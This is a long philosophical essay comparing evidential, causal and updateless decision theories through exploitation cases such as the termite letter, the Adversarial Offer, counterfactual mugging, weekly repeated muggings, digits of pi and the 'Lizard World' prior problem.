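Ahmed has defended EDT at length, most recently in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021). In a passage written with Price and quoted by Weatherson, he gives the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. The same argument seems at first to favor paying the predictor. Among people who get a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000.

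These figures are misleading in the same way as the low death rate of a hospital that turns away dying patients. Refusers get letters only when they have termites, so those who get one are a very unlucky group. Among everyone the predictor investigates, refusers are $990 better off on average.

An evidentialist could answer that Ada should compare herself with people who have the same evidence, including a letter. This isn't special pleading, because by the same rule she should compare herself in Newcomb's problem with everyone who faces the closed box, and one-boxers are richer in that group. But her willingness to pay helps determine whether she gets a letter, and a critic can reasonably ask why a group selected in this way should be the standard.

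Ahmed has also questioned whether some comparisons of this kind are fair. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a two-stage problem in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents. Ahmed replied that the two kinds of agent face different problems at the first stage because they expect to choose differently at the second. One could dismiss the $990 on similar grounds, since an EDT agent knows beforehand that she would pay. But payers and refusers who receive letters differ too, since the payers expect a sound house and the refusers expect termites. Weatherson observes that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about the box's contents. If that makes a comparison unfair, the argument from riches doesn't support one-boxing either.

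A better defence, which doesn't compare fortunes, is that news can change what a choice is evidence for. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use this point to explain how an EDT agent can justify judging the same choice differently before and after she learns something, and they cite Ahmed and Price on it. Before Ada reads the letter, her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites. Once she has read it, whether she pays is conclusive evidence of whether there are termites, so each judgement fits the evidence she has at the time.

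Ada isn't deceiving herself either, since her belief that her house is sound is true. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended manipulating beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine.

This defence shows that EDT is coherent, but Ada still loses the money. Before the letter arrives, she would pay a friend up to $990 to make sure she refuses. Her $1,000 buys no useful information, because a refuser who knows that the predictor is investigating gets the same good news free when no letter comes. Someone who thinks an agent should always choose by her current evidence can accept this loss, but for anyone else it is a good reason to reject EDT or to change when agents apply it.

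### What the sender has to know

Isaacs and Levinstein think that John's rigged light is a stronger case against EDT than the letter, partly because the letter needs an exotic predictor. But the predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and the letter honestly describes its prediction and how reliable it is. With a 1% prior chance of termites, the letter has these effects:

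| Predictor's accuracy | Chance of termites if Ada pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% | about $500,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% | about $82,000 |
| 60% | 0.7% | 1.5% | about $8,200 |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | nothing |

An accuracy of about 51.3% is enough to extract $1,000. The sender must also know whether the house has termites.

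A careless sender does much worse. If he writes to everyone without checking anything, the chance of termites stays at 1% whatever Ada does, and she keeps her money. If he checks for termites but assumes that everyone pays, he writes only to people with sound houses. Ada can then take the letter as proof that her house is sound, so she has no reason to pay.

This complicates the sender's most profitable plan, which *termite dilemma* describes. He finds the EDT agents in town whose houses are sound and writes to them. The plan works only if Ada believes that he also writes to refusers who have termites. Those refusers get a valuable warning free, and writing to them keeps the scheme credible. He needs to write to only a few. If he is 99% accurate and writes to one in ten of the refusers with termites, refusing still raises Ada's chance of termites to about 9%, and she would pay up to about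 $91,000.

A sender who is right about most people may also be unable to exploit Ada, because his method has to track her own decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. Suppose the sender predicts this way and is usually right. If Ada knows his method and her own eye color, she already knows what he predicted, so she learns nothing more about the termites from her choice.

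Acting irrationally therefore gives a sender no advantage. He has to follow the rule, but he doesn't have to be rational, since Ada would also pay someone who followed it out of habit and burned the money. A fraud who only pretends to follow the rule can succeed if Ada believes him, but a CDT agent is just as vulnerable to a fraud who claims he can kill termites.

### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

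CDT agents can also lose money to a predictor, as in Casper's two-box game, and the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's "Adversarial Offer", a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so his expected gain from buying is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and an EDT agent buys nothing.

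A CDT agent buys a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy neither box, the first box or the second:

```
P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁
Sum               = 1 + p₀
```

The sum is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. He holds these probabilities fixed when he considers buying, so he seems to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average by buying that box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

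The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier offer. She makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and can't bind himself to refuse. On Monday he expects, as an outside observer would, that the purchase will lose him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. An EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

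The seller only needs to predict the buyer better than chance, which weakens the objection a defender of CDT might make that a rational buyer is unpredictable. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Buying then seems worth at least 5 cents to the buyer, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that has played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

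Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. However, CDT never recommends tossing over picking the box he prefers, and a seller who sees him toss a coin could empty both boxes. A more promising repair is for the buyer to use several probability distributions and judge each option by whichever one makes it look worst. He then buys nothing, because each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the Adversarial Offer is a serious problem for orthodox CDT, but not for every theory that recommends two-boxing.

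### If every theory has its own attacker

The comment *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that losing to blackmail doesn't make EDT worse than its rivals, because any theory would do badly in a world where attackers single out its followers. But the letter writer and the box seller respond only to what they predict the agent will do, so both problems pass Yudkowsky and Soares's test for a fair scenario.

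EDT can also be exploited without a predictor. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes an agent who wakes in a white room and gives a probability of 2/3 to also waking, on another day, in a black one. She is offered a bet that gains her 18 in total if she wakes in both rooms and accepts both times, and loses her 24 if she wakes only in the white room. Accepting now is strong evidence that she accepts in the black room too, so she values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. Combined with another bet, this one guarantees her a loss. A CDT agent ignores the black room when she decides in the white one, and avoids the loss.

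CDT and EDT agents also share a weakness. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher with a computer virus that would cost an agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, both theories recommend paying because it is cheaper, so the researcher has reason to attack agents who follow either one.

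Counting such cases doesn't tell us which theory is right. In Weatherson's example, EDT does worse than one version of CDT, but that result depends on the size of one prize. A player sees a coin toss and then chooses Up or Down, and a predictor who knows her strategy but not the toss tries to guess how the coin landed. EDT agents average 42 points and followers of that version of CDT average 127. The two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, but most of the 127 comes from a prize of 400 that a player can win only after heads. If the prize were between 0 and 60, EDT agents would average more, though neither theory's advice would change.

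Exploitability still matters in practice. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, people have a reason to set up a case in which the agent hands them money, whereas nobody profits from offering Newcomb's problem. By that standard, both theories have a flaw. The letter writer can take more at once than the box seller, but unlike the seller, he needs to know something that Ada doesn't know and cares about a great deal.

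The two flaws also differ in how easily the agent can fix them by choosing a policy in advance. An EDT agent who chooses at any time before she opens the letter will decide to refuse, even if the predictor has already posted it. A CDT agent who chooses on Monday saves the $0.20 but still decides to buy a box, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. To decide against buying, he would have to choose before then, while his choice could still affect the prediction.

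## Updateless agents that pay for outcomes that did not happen

An agent who follows UDT always chooses her policy in advance, which protects her from both the letter writer and the box seller. But the policy that is best in advance sometimes requires her to hand over money after she has lost any chance of getting something for it.

The standard example comes from Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor whom Ada knows to be honest tells her that he has tossed a fair coin. It fell tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had fallen heads, he would have worked out whether she would pay after tails, and given her $10,000 if so. Ada had never heard of him before today and will never meet him again. Before the toss, the two policies were worth

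```
Pay if asked:     0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100  =  $4,950
Refuse if asked:                                      $0
```

But Ada now knows that the coin fell tails, so paying would cost her $100 and bring her nothing. CDT and EDT agents refuse, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Paying can't cause the coin to have fallen heads, and it isn't evidence that it did. A UDT agent pays because it chooses using its prior, which gives heads a 50% chance. An FDT agent pays if it chooses a whole policy before taking the coin into account but refuses if it first updates on tails, and versions of FDT differ on which it does.

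On some interpretations of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a random event happens, each in its own branch of reality, so Ada's payment might enrich another Ada who really exists. Nesov rules this out by supposing that the coin falls the same way in almost every branch. So nobody who exists, apart from the predictor, is better off because Ada paid.

### The case for paying

If Ada had heard about the offer yesterday, she would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she refuses. CDT and EDT agents would sign it too, and would pay up to $4,950 for the chance. Agents following either theory would therefore stop themselves from acting on its later advice. An agent that could rewrite its own program before the toss would turn itself into one that pays. A UDT agent doesn't need a contract or a rewrite, since it already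 does what it would have committed to.

Soares and Fallenstein consider the prisoner's dilemma against a copy from a designer's standpoint. Someone programming an agent that will face its own copy should make it cooperate, whatever CDT recommends once the game has begun. Likewise, someone who wrote Ada's program before the toss and wanted her to be rich would have her pay.

Readers of Nesov's post offered stories to make paying feel more natural. In one, a company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But unlike in Nesov's case, he actually spent the money, you will go on living next door to him, and he would presumably have given you the winnings without first working out whether you would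 have repaid him for a losing ticket.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* is a closer match. Ada draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. He then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. The opponent does best by stating his true belief. Suppose Ada draws a low card. If she shows it, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, he says 50% and she loses 25 cents. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, he will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Hiding every card loses her 25 cents on average, while showing low cards loses her 50. So Ada should hide her low card and pay 25 cents, even though hiding low cards only benefits her when she draws a high one. The opponent only has to understand how she thinks, so this case is much less exotic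 than Nesov's predictor.

A symmetrical version of the mugging seems to favour paying even more clearly, but it doesn't show that Ada should pay when no reward can follow. In this version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then gives Ada $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 for certain, and someone who never pays makes nothing. This is a problem for CDT, but an EDT agent can pay without caring about the result that didn't happen, because paying now is good evidence that she would also have paid after that result, and so that she will get the $10,000.

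### The case for refusing

Ada knows that the coin fell tails, and paying would help no one she cares about. She would have committed herself to paying if she had known about the offer, but she didn't, so she made no commitment. Similarly, a man who would have bet on a losing horse if he had been at the racetrack owes the bookmaker nothing.

Defenders of paying reply that payers do better on average. This reply is circular, because the average includes the case in which the coin fell heads, and the two sides disagree about whether Ada should still count that case. It is equally circular to tell a UDT agent that heads no longer matters because she has seen tails.

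Higher stakes make paying harder to accept. One reader of Nesov's post imagined that the predictor would have explained how to build safe and beneficial AI if the coin had fallen heads, but now asks you to murder 15 people. Another reader said they would do it if they trusted the predictor. A third objected that anyone who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane. That is a good reason to refuse such an offer in real life, but it doesn't apply to the $100 version, which stipulates that Ada trusts the predictor.

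### Binding yourself in advance

Philosophers had already argued about similar cases under the name of binding, which means irrevocably committing yourself to a future course of action. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece can make the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take the first hundred pieces and stop.

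Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with Eve's decision theory and that she is merely unlucky that she can't bind herself. A CDT or EDT agent could say the same about the predictor's coin. It would have been nice to be bound to pay, but she wasn't, so she keeps her $100.

Meacham rejects this defence because Eve can't bind herself in the original case. Omniscience would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. The defence would work if no decision rule could save someone who can't bind herself, but some rules can. One is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do, given her initial beliefs and desires. Its evidential version is very close to UDT.

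Other philosophers, including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, had argued that an agent should sometimes stick to her plans even when she would now prefer to abandon them. Their theories could keep Eve in Eden if she had planned to stop. Ada never made a plan about the predictor, so the theories give her no obvious reason to pay. Cohesive decision theory doesn't require an earlier plan or commitment, and it tells her to pay.

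Meacham considers the natural objection that an agent should act on what she believes now. He replies that this assumes what it sets out to prove if "should" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He thinks we are justified in accepting a cohesive theory to the extent that its advice seems intuitively right. The theory's advice seems right in Eve's case but less so in Ada's, since many people feel that Ada should keep her money. The theory also tells an alcoholic to go to a bar, because the best strategy is to enjoy the atmosphere and not drink, even if she knows she will probably drink once she is there.

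It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the ones an agent happened to have first, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. But someone with no evidence has never thought about predictors and coins. *Embedded Agency* similarly points out that UDT works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities over time, so there may be no fact about what Ada's earlier self would have committed to.

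### Paying in case you are a simulation

CDT agents may have a reason to pay that doesn't involve earlier selves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million, so according to CDT, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

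The same reasoning applies to the coin. If it falls heads, the predictor has to find out what Ada would do after tails, and he might do so by simulating an Ada who hears that it fell tails. Then exactly one Ada hears "tails" whichever way the coin falls, so on hearing it she should think she has a 50% chance of being simulated. If she is, paying causes the real Ada to receive $10,000. If she isn't, paying costs her $100. As long as she would care about the real Ada's money even if she were simulated, the expected value of paying is $4,950 according to CDT.

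An Ada who pays for this reason doesn't know which world is real, so she isn't mugging herself for the sake of an unreal one. However, she has to accept that the predictor's statement "the coin fell tails" might be false, since he is honest only with the real Ada. The argument also works only if he runs a simulation detailed enough for her to wonder whether she is in it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is certain to match her act, however the predictor makes it, but this suggestion is much harder to believe.

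If whatever depends on the agent's policy changes smoothly with it, they can also construct beliefs under which CDT permits the policy that looks best in advance, though CDT may permit others too. If the change is abrupt, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT permit that policy.

### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which paying is harder to defend. Suppose Ada pays. A week later the predictor returns, asks for another $100, and explains that he is still using the same coin toss. He will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have brought her $10,000 every week that she would have paid after tails.

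According to Ada's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so if she follows UDT and can afford it, she pays every week. After 100 weeks she has given away $10,000, and she will never receive anything.

When there is a single coin and it has fallen tails, only the prior supports the policy of paying. With more tosses, the payers' experience would support it too. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, a payer would soon be rich in the actual world, because about half the tosses would fall heads. If a thousand people each faced one toss of their own, the payers among them would make $4,950 each on average.

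Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning, which lets an agent ignore what it has learned recently but requires it to take every piece of evidence into account eventually. For instance, Ada might ignore everything she had learned in the past year. She would then pay for a year, $5,200 in total, and stop. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, she would keep paying, because she would always be ignoring the latest toss.

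Demski imagines a critic replying that this only brings back the old inconsistency. At the start, Ada expects each payment in the second year to be worth $4,950, so she would want to prevent herself from ending the payments. In the critic's view, an agent that follows UDT gives up money in the actual case only when it has a good reason, and Demski is asking it to ignore good reasons. Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose we were building an AI system to follow UDT using humanity's prior, and had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want the system to find out which one was right rather than treat each as 50% likely forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to use.

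This is a good argument for correcting a prior that turns out to be wrong. It may not justify Ada in refusing to pay, because she has found no error in her prior and has only learned how a fair coin landed. Demski doesn't firmly endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and offers it mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

A different idea is to treat the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor will come five times, Ada has $500, and she chooses the number of payments that gives the largest product of her final wealth after heads and after tails:

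| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She should pay twice and then refuse. Demski admits that this is only a sketch, because the Ada who sees tails has no reason to enter a bargain from which she gains nothing. The calculation also has a simpler interpretation, since maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of her wealth. An ordinary UDT agent would therefore also pay twice if each doubling of her wealth were worth the same to her. She would stop because she was running out of money, not because she had learned that the coin fell tails.

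### A digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks Ada for $100. If it had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on finding it even. Before she calculates the digit, Ada might reasonably think odd and even equally likely, which gives paying the same expected value as before, $4,950. But if she pays, she does so for the sake of an outcome that is mathematically impossible, unlike the coin falling heads.

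Nesov thinks this makes no difference. To show that the predictor could still do his part, Nesov considers the next digit, which is 5. The predictor has to find out what Ada would do if the digit were even. If she is a program, the predictor can find the part that calculates the digit, replace its output with "even", and run the rest.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a reason for paying even after seeing a proof of the digit. Suppose Ada must write her decision rule now, when she lacks the computing power to work out the digit, but will have that power when the predictor arrives. Since she now thinks both answers equally likely, she would probably write a rule under which she pays.

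Several readers doubted that the problem makes sense. One asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the question were whether 0 is even, and how the predictor could work out what he would do if 0 were odd. The same reader later argued that even for a digit of pi, there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit were different, because the result depends on how the predictor alters the program. The predictor can, however, work out what Ada would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even, by running her program with that message as its input.

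This works if Ada has to take the predictor's word for whether the digit is even, but a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that it fails if she checks for herself. If the digit is odd, she can't correctly verify that it is even, so there is no fact about what she would do after verifying it. The predictor could instead imagine that she miscalculated, but then if Ada found that the digit was even, she would have to wonder whether her own mind was malfunctioning.

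*Doubts about Updatelessness* develops this objection for an agent that uses logical induction, in which many simple traders bet on mathematical statements. Some traders calculate pi by known methods, and others by methods nobody has discovered yet. Some estimate the digits by random sampling, some encrypt their calculations, and some constantly check themselves for tampering and report an error if they find any. To make the agent believe that a digit of pi is different, a predictor has to change all of these calculations, then everything connected with them, until he has changed the whole of mathematics.

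The predictor could change only the calculations he can find, but then he rewards agents for how they think. Suppose he gives money if the digit is 1 and asks for it if the digit is 0. The digit is 1, and agents A and B both know this. The predictor tampers with each to see what it would do if the digit were 0. A's calculations are hard to find, so the altered A still believes that the digit is 1. It expects never to have to pay, so it agrees to a policy of paying, and the real A gets the money. The altered B believes that the digit is 0 and refuses, so the real B gets nothing. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair. The problem would also fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test for a fair scenario.

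The essay recommends that an agent use only the evidence that the predictor will keep the same when he imagines the other case, and choose a policy after learning it. Suppose he asks her for $1 if a hidden bit is 0, and gives her $2 if the bit is 1 and she would have paid had it been 0. She can look at a hint that matches the bit 75% of the time. If she doesn't look, her best policy is to pay, which is worth 50 cents on average. If she looks and the hint is 0, she should refuse, because a policy of paying would then be worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. If the hint is 1, a policy of paying is worth $1.25. Looking therefore raises her average to 62.5 cents, as long as the predictor keeps the hint the same when he imagines the bit being different. If he changes the hint to match, she does better to commit to paying before she looks.

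In the essay's view, an agent that pays over a digit of pi is trying to control the predictor's calculation and needn't care about impossible worlds. This makes paying much less mysterious, but it leaves no general rule about when to pay, because whether Ada should pay now depends on details of the predictor's method that she is unlikely to know.

### Learning from calculation but not from observation

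A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes that an agent should keep its prior about physics but update on what it learns about logic. In the simplest version, Ada pays after a coin toss, because she learned the result by observation, but refuses to pay over a digit of pi once she has calculated it. Thinking harder then never leaves her worse off by her own standards. She loses money if predictors often use mathematical facts, but there is little reason to expect this.

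The line is difficult to draw, because if Ada reads the digit off a calculator, she both observes a physical object and learns the result of a calculation. Nesov describes a case that falls on both sides. Suppose the predictor chooses at random which digit to ask about, and happens to choose the 10,000th. The value of that digit is a mathematical fact, but the choice of digit was random. Under the proposal, Ada should pay if he drew the number 10,000 from a hat and refuse if he was always going to use it. This is consistent, but it is odd that her decision should depend on how he chose the digit.

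The proposal also doesn't address the weekly visits by itself, because Ada learned by observation that the coin fell tails. The commenter believed that a more formal version would lead to something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

### Who gains when Ada pays

An honest predictor isn't exploiting Ada. He gains $100 after tails, but he loses an average of $4,950 each time he makes the offer to someone who pays.

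A dishonest predictor could exploit an updateless agent by looking up digits of pi until he finds an even one, then claiming that he would have paid out on an odd one. When a reader raised this problem, Nesov replied that the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. Ada has to believe that, but not very firmly. Suppose she follows UDT, and her prior is that a fraction *h* of such offers come from honest predictors and the rest from frauds who always ask for $100. She pays when *h* × $4,950 is more than (1 − *h*) × $100, which happens when *h* is above about 2%. CDT and EDT agents lose nothing to this fraud, because they refuse to pay any predictor, honest or not.

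Even with an honest predictor, Ada's payment is self-mugging if we measure the loss by her current beliefs or by what actually happens. Defenders of UDT measure it by her prior, and say she only lost a bet that was worth taking. Paying in response to the termite letter is self-mugging even when the loss is measured by the agent's prior.

That is a reasonable defence of a single payment on a coin toss, particularly for someone who expects to meet many predictors with many coins. It is weaker if every payment depends on the same toss, because Ada could then never learn from experience that the policy had stopped being worthwhile. It is weakest if the payment depends on a digit of pi that she has already calculated. Her prior gave an odd digit a 50% chance only because she hadn't yet calculated it, and there may be no fact about what she would have done if the digit had been different.

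## How an unlikely hypothesis in the prior can dictate conduct

An updateless agent can lose money because of a world that exists only as an unlikely hypothesis in her prior. This can happen even if nobody mentions that world to her, whereas the predictor with the coin has to turn up and ask for money.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of Lizard World. Suppose Ada's prior gives her a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living among lizards who admire agents that act on their current evidence. The lizards can work out what she would do on Earth, and they reward her richly if she would do what an updating theory recommends. Ada lives on Earth. When the predictor says that his coin fell tails and asks for $100, she refuses because refusing is part of the policy that the lizards reward, even though UDT is famous for recommending that she pay.

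Refusing may look sensible, but that is luck, because the lizards could reward anything. Let *q* be the prior probability of Lizard World, R the reward there, and *c* what the act costs on Earth. A UDT agent performs the act whenever

```
q × R  >  (1 − q) × c
```

Suppose Ada gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, and the lizards there pay $1,000,000,000 to anyone who would burn $100 on Earth. By her prior, the policy of burning the money has an expected gain of $1,000 and an expected loss of just under $100, so she burns it. She does this even though she can see that she is on Earth, because she still compares policies by her prior. CDT and EDT agents drop the hypothesis as soon as they see where they are, so they keep the $100.

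This is a pure case of self-mugging, since nobody on Earth asks for the money or gains from its loss. A defender of UDT can still say the bet was worth taking, as with the coin. But the coin would have made Ada rich half the time, whereas this bet fails 999,999 times in a million, and a prior may contain a great many such bets.

### Why the prior contains such worlds

An agent who doesn't know what sort of world she will find herself in can't simply give Lizard World a probability of zero. She needs a prior that covers many worlds, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. Solomonoff's prior, a standard idealization of learning from scratch, gives some weight to every world that a computer program can generate, and each extra bit in a world's program halves that world's weight.

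A world that takes 20 bits more to describe than ours therefore has about a millionth of its weight. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer text, and Lizard World presumably needs more than that. But a few extra characters can increase the reward by far more than they reduce the weight. Writing "10^100" instead of "10^9" takes two more characters, which divides the weight by about 65,000 and multiplies the reward by 10^91. If there is no limit to how much an outcome can be worth, the lower weight of worlds with long descriptions does little to stop them from dictating conduct.

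A limit on utility helps considerably. If nothing could be worth more than $1 billion to Ada, a single hypothesis less likely than one in ten million could never make her burn $100. A one-in-a-million hypothesis could add at most $1,000 to the expected value of her policy, so it could never make her burn more than about $1,000 in total, however long she lived. But strange worlds with a combined probability of 1% could still cost her about $10 million.

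The lizards' world need not be very complicated, because its description doesn't have to pick out Earth. The lizards could reward conduct in many worlds at once, which takes less to describe. If utility has a limit, each world's share of the reward would then shrink, unless the lizards rewarded only agents who complied in every world.

Demski originally wrote that a UDT agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, but later conceded that this was too strong. The revised claim is that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations in which other possible worlds influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

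### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

A reader who objected to the stronger claim pointed out that a prior with lizards who reward burning money also contains lizards who punish it. If the two kinds are equally likely and the rewards are as large as the punishments, they cancel out, just as the possibilities did when Ada was ignorant about hopping and donations.

But the balance has to be quite exact. In the example, lizards who reward burning add $1,000 to the value of burning, so lizards who reward keeping the money must add at least $900 to the value of keeping it. If the reward were $1 trillion, the figures would be $1,000,000 and $999,900, and the two sides would have to match to within 0.01%. In Solomonoff's prior, one extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight, so rough symmetry isn't enough when the stakes are high.

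The same question arises for Pascal's mugging. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), an unarmed mugger promises Pascal a fantastic number of days of bliss in exchange for his wallet. The mugger remarks that Pascal doesn't need to meet anyone, because he could imagine that the next person he talks to will secretly reward him for handing over his wallet.

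Their answer is that there could be many muggers. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal the same bliss precisely because he kept his wallet, and this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger draws attention only to remote possibilities that favor handing over the wallet. Once Pascal pairs each of these with a matching possibility that favors keeping it, he has only the loss of the wallet left to consider.

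Hiller and Hasan don't think all small chances cancel out. They say Pascal should step away from a mugger who might knock him out, because distance makes this less likely and nothing about staying close offsets that benefit. They also accept that if the remote rewards didn't cancel out, perhaps he should pay. They note that Yudkowsky, who devised the problem, denied that this sort of reply resolves it.

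The reply works best for a person whose attention someone else has steered toward one hypothesis. An ideal UDT agent can't have overlooked the opposite hypotheses, because she has already included every hypothesis in the sum. Pascal can reasonably say that he knows of no reason to favor either side, but an agent with a definite prior gets a definite answer, which may favor one side.

Part of Hiller and Hasan's argument also relies on evidence. Anyone with such vast powers would hardly bother to take a wallet, so the attempt suggests that the mugger lacks them. But Ada can't change her prior in response to what she sees, so no evidence can affect whether the lizards balance in it.

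### Gods who reward odd acts

Wei Dai replied to Demski that updating agents have the same problem. Such an agent might avoid apples all her life because she thinks it likely that a god who never otherwise intervenes rewards people after death for not eating them. A reasonable prior would presumably make such gods very improbable, and Dai asked why reasonable priors wouldn't solve the lizard problem too.

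Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior supports him, because an updating agent can never see evidence against the threat of eternal punishment while she conforms. They also show that if she cares only about a finite stretch of time, then for any policy there is a prior that gives every computable world some weight and still makes that policy the only optimal one.

But the parallel is only partial. Suppose each of the following hypotheses has a prior probability of one in a million and a reward of $1 billion:

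| Hypothesis | Updating agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| A god rewards people after death for burning $100 | Burns it | Burns it |
| A god rewards people for burning $100 and always appears in the sky first; nothing appears | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Lizards in another world reward Ada for being someone who would burn $100 on Earth | Keeps it | Burns it |

The god who pays after death is consistent with everything either agent will ever see, so Dai is right about that case. The god who always appears in the sky is harmless to both. An updateless Ada loses nothing in his world by adopting the policy of burning the money only if he appears. She burns money on Earth only because the lizards pay for what she would do after seeing things she would never see in their world. More generally, Demski and colleagues say that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated when its act has a negligible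 effect on both how likely the other possibilities are and how well things go in them.

So UDT agents share the updating agent's problem and have another one. Demski adds that updating agents have better remedies. Evidence can count against a strange hypothesis, and whoever trains the agent can correct its estimates of value directly. Neither remedy lowers the prior probability of Lizard World. Favoring simple hypotheses doesn't help much either, since worlds like this may not be very complicated.

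The cases also differ in whether exploration helps. Meulemans and colleagues note that Thompson sampling can ease the problem of the dogmatic prior. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. Sooner or later she departs from the dogmatic policy, finds that no punishment follows, and stops fearing it. Exploration can't refute the hypothesis of a god who rewards people only after death, or the one about the lizards. Ada could keep her $100 every day for a year without learning anything that bears on her prior.

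### Learning late, or limiting the links

Eventual Learning, which lets an agent ignore evidence for a while but not forever, easily handles Lizard World. Suppose that on day *t* of her life Ada uses everything she had learned by day *t*/2. On day 1 she sees that she lives on Earth, so from day 2 onwards she ignores the lizards. But she still pays a predictor who tosses a coin on day 1,000 and asks for money at once, because she ignores the result until day 2,000.

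The condition doesn't say how long the delay should be. An ordinary updating agent, who uses all her evidence immediately, satisfies it. An agent who always waits a century before using her evidence also satisfies it, but a human who did that would never learn anything.

The main drawback, which Demski's imaginary critic raised about the weekly payments, is that Ada would want to prevent her own learning. On day 1, a binding promise to burn $100 next week is worth about $900 to her, so if she can rewrite her own program that day, she will remove the part that makes her learn.

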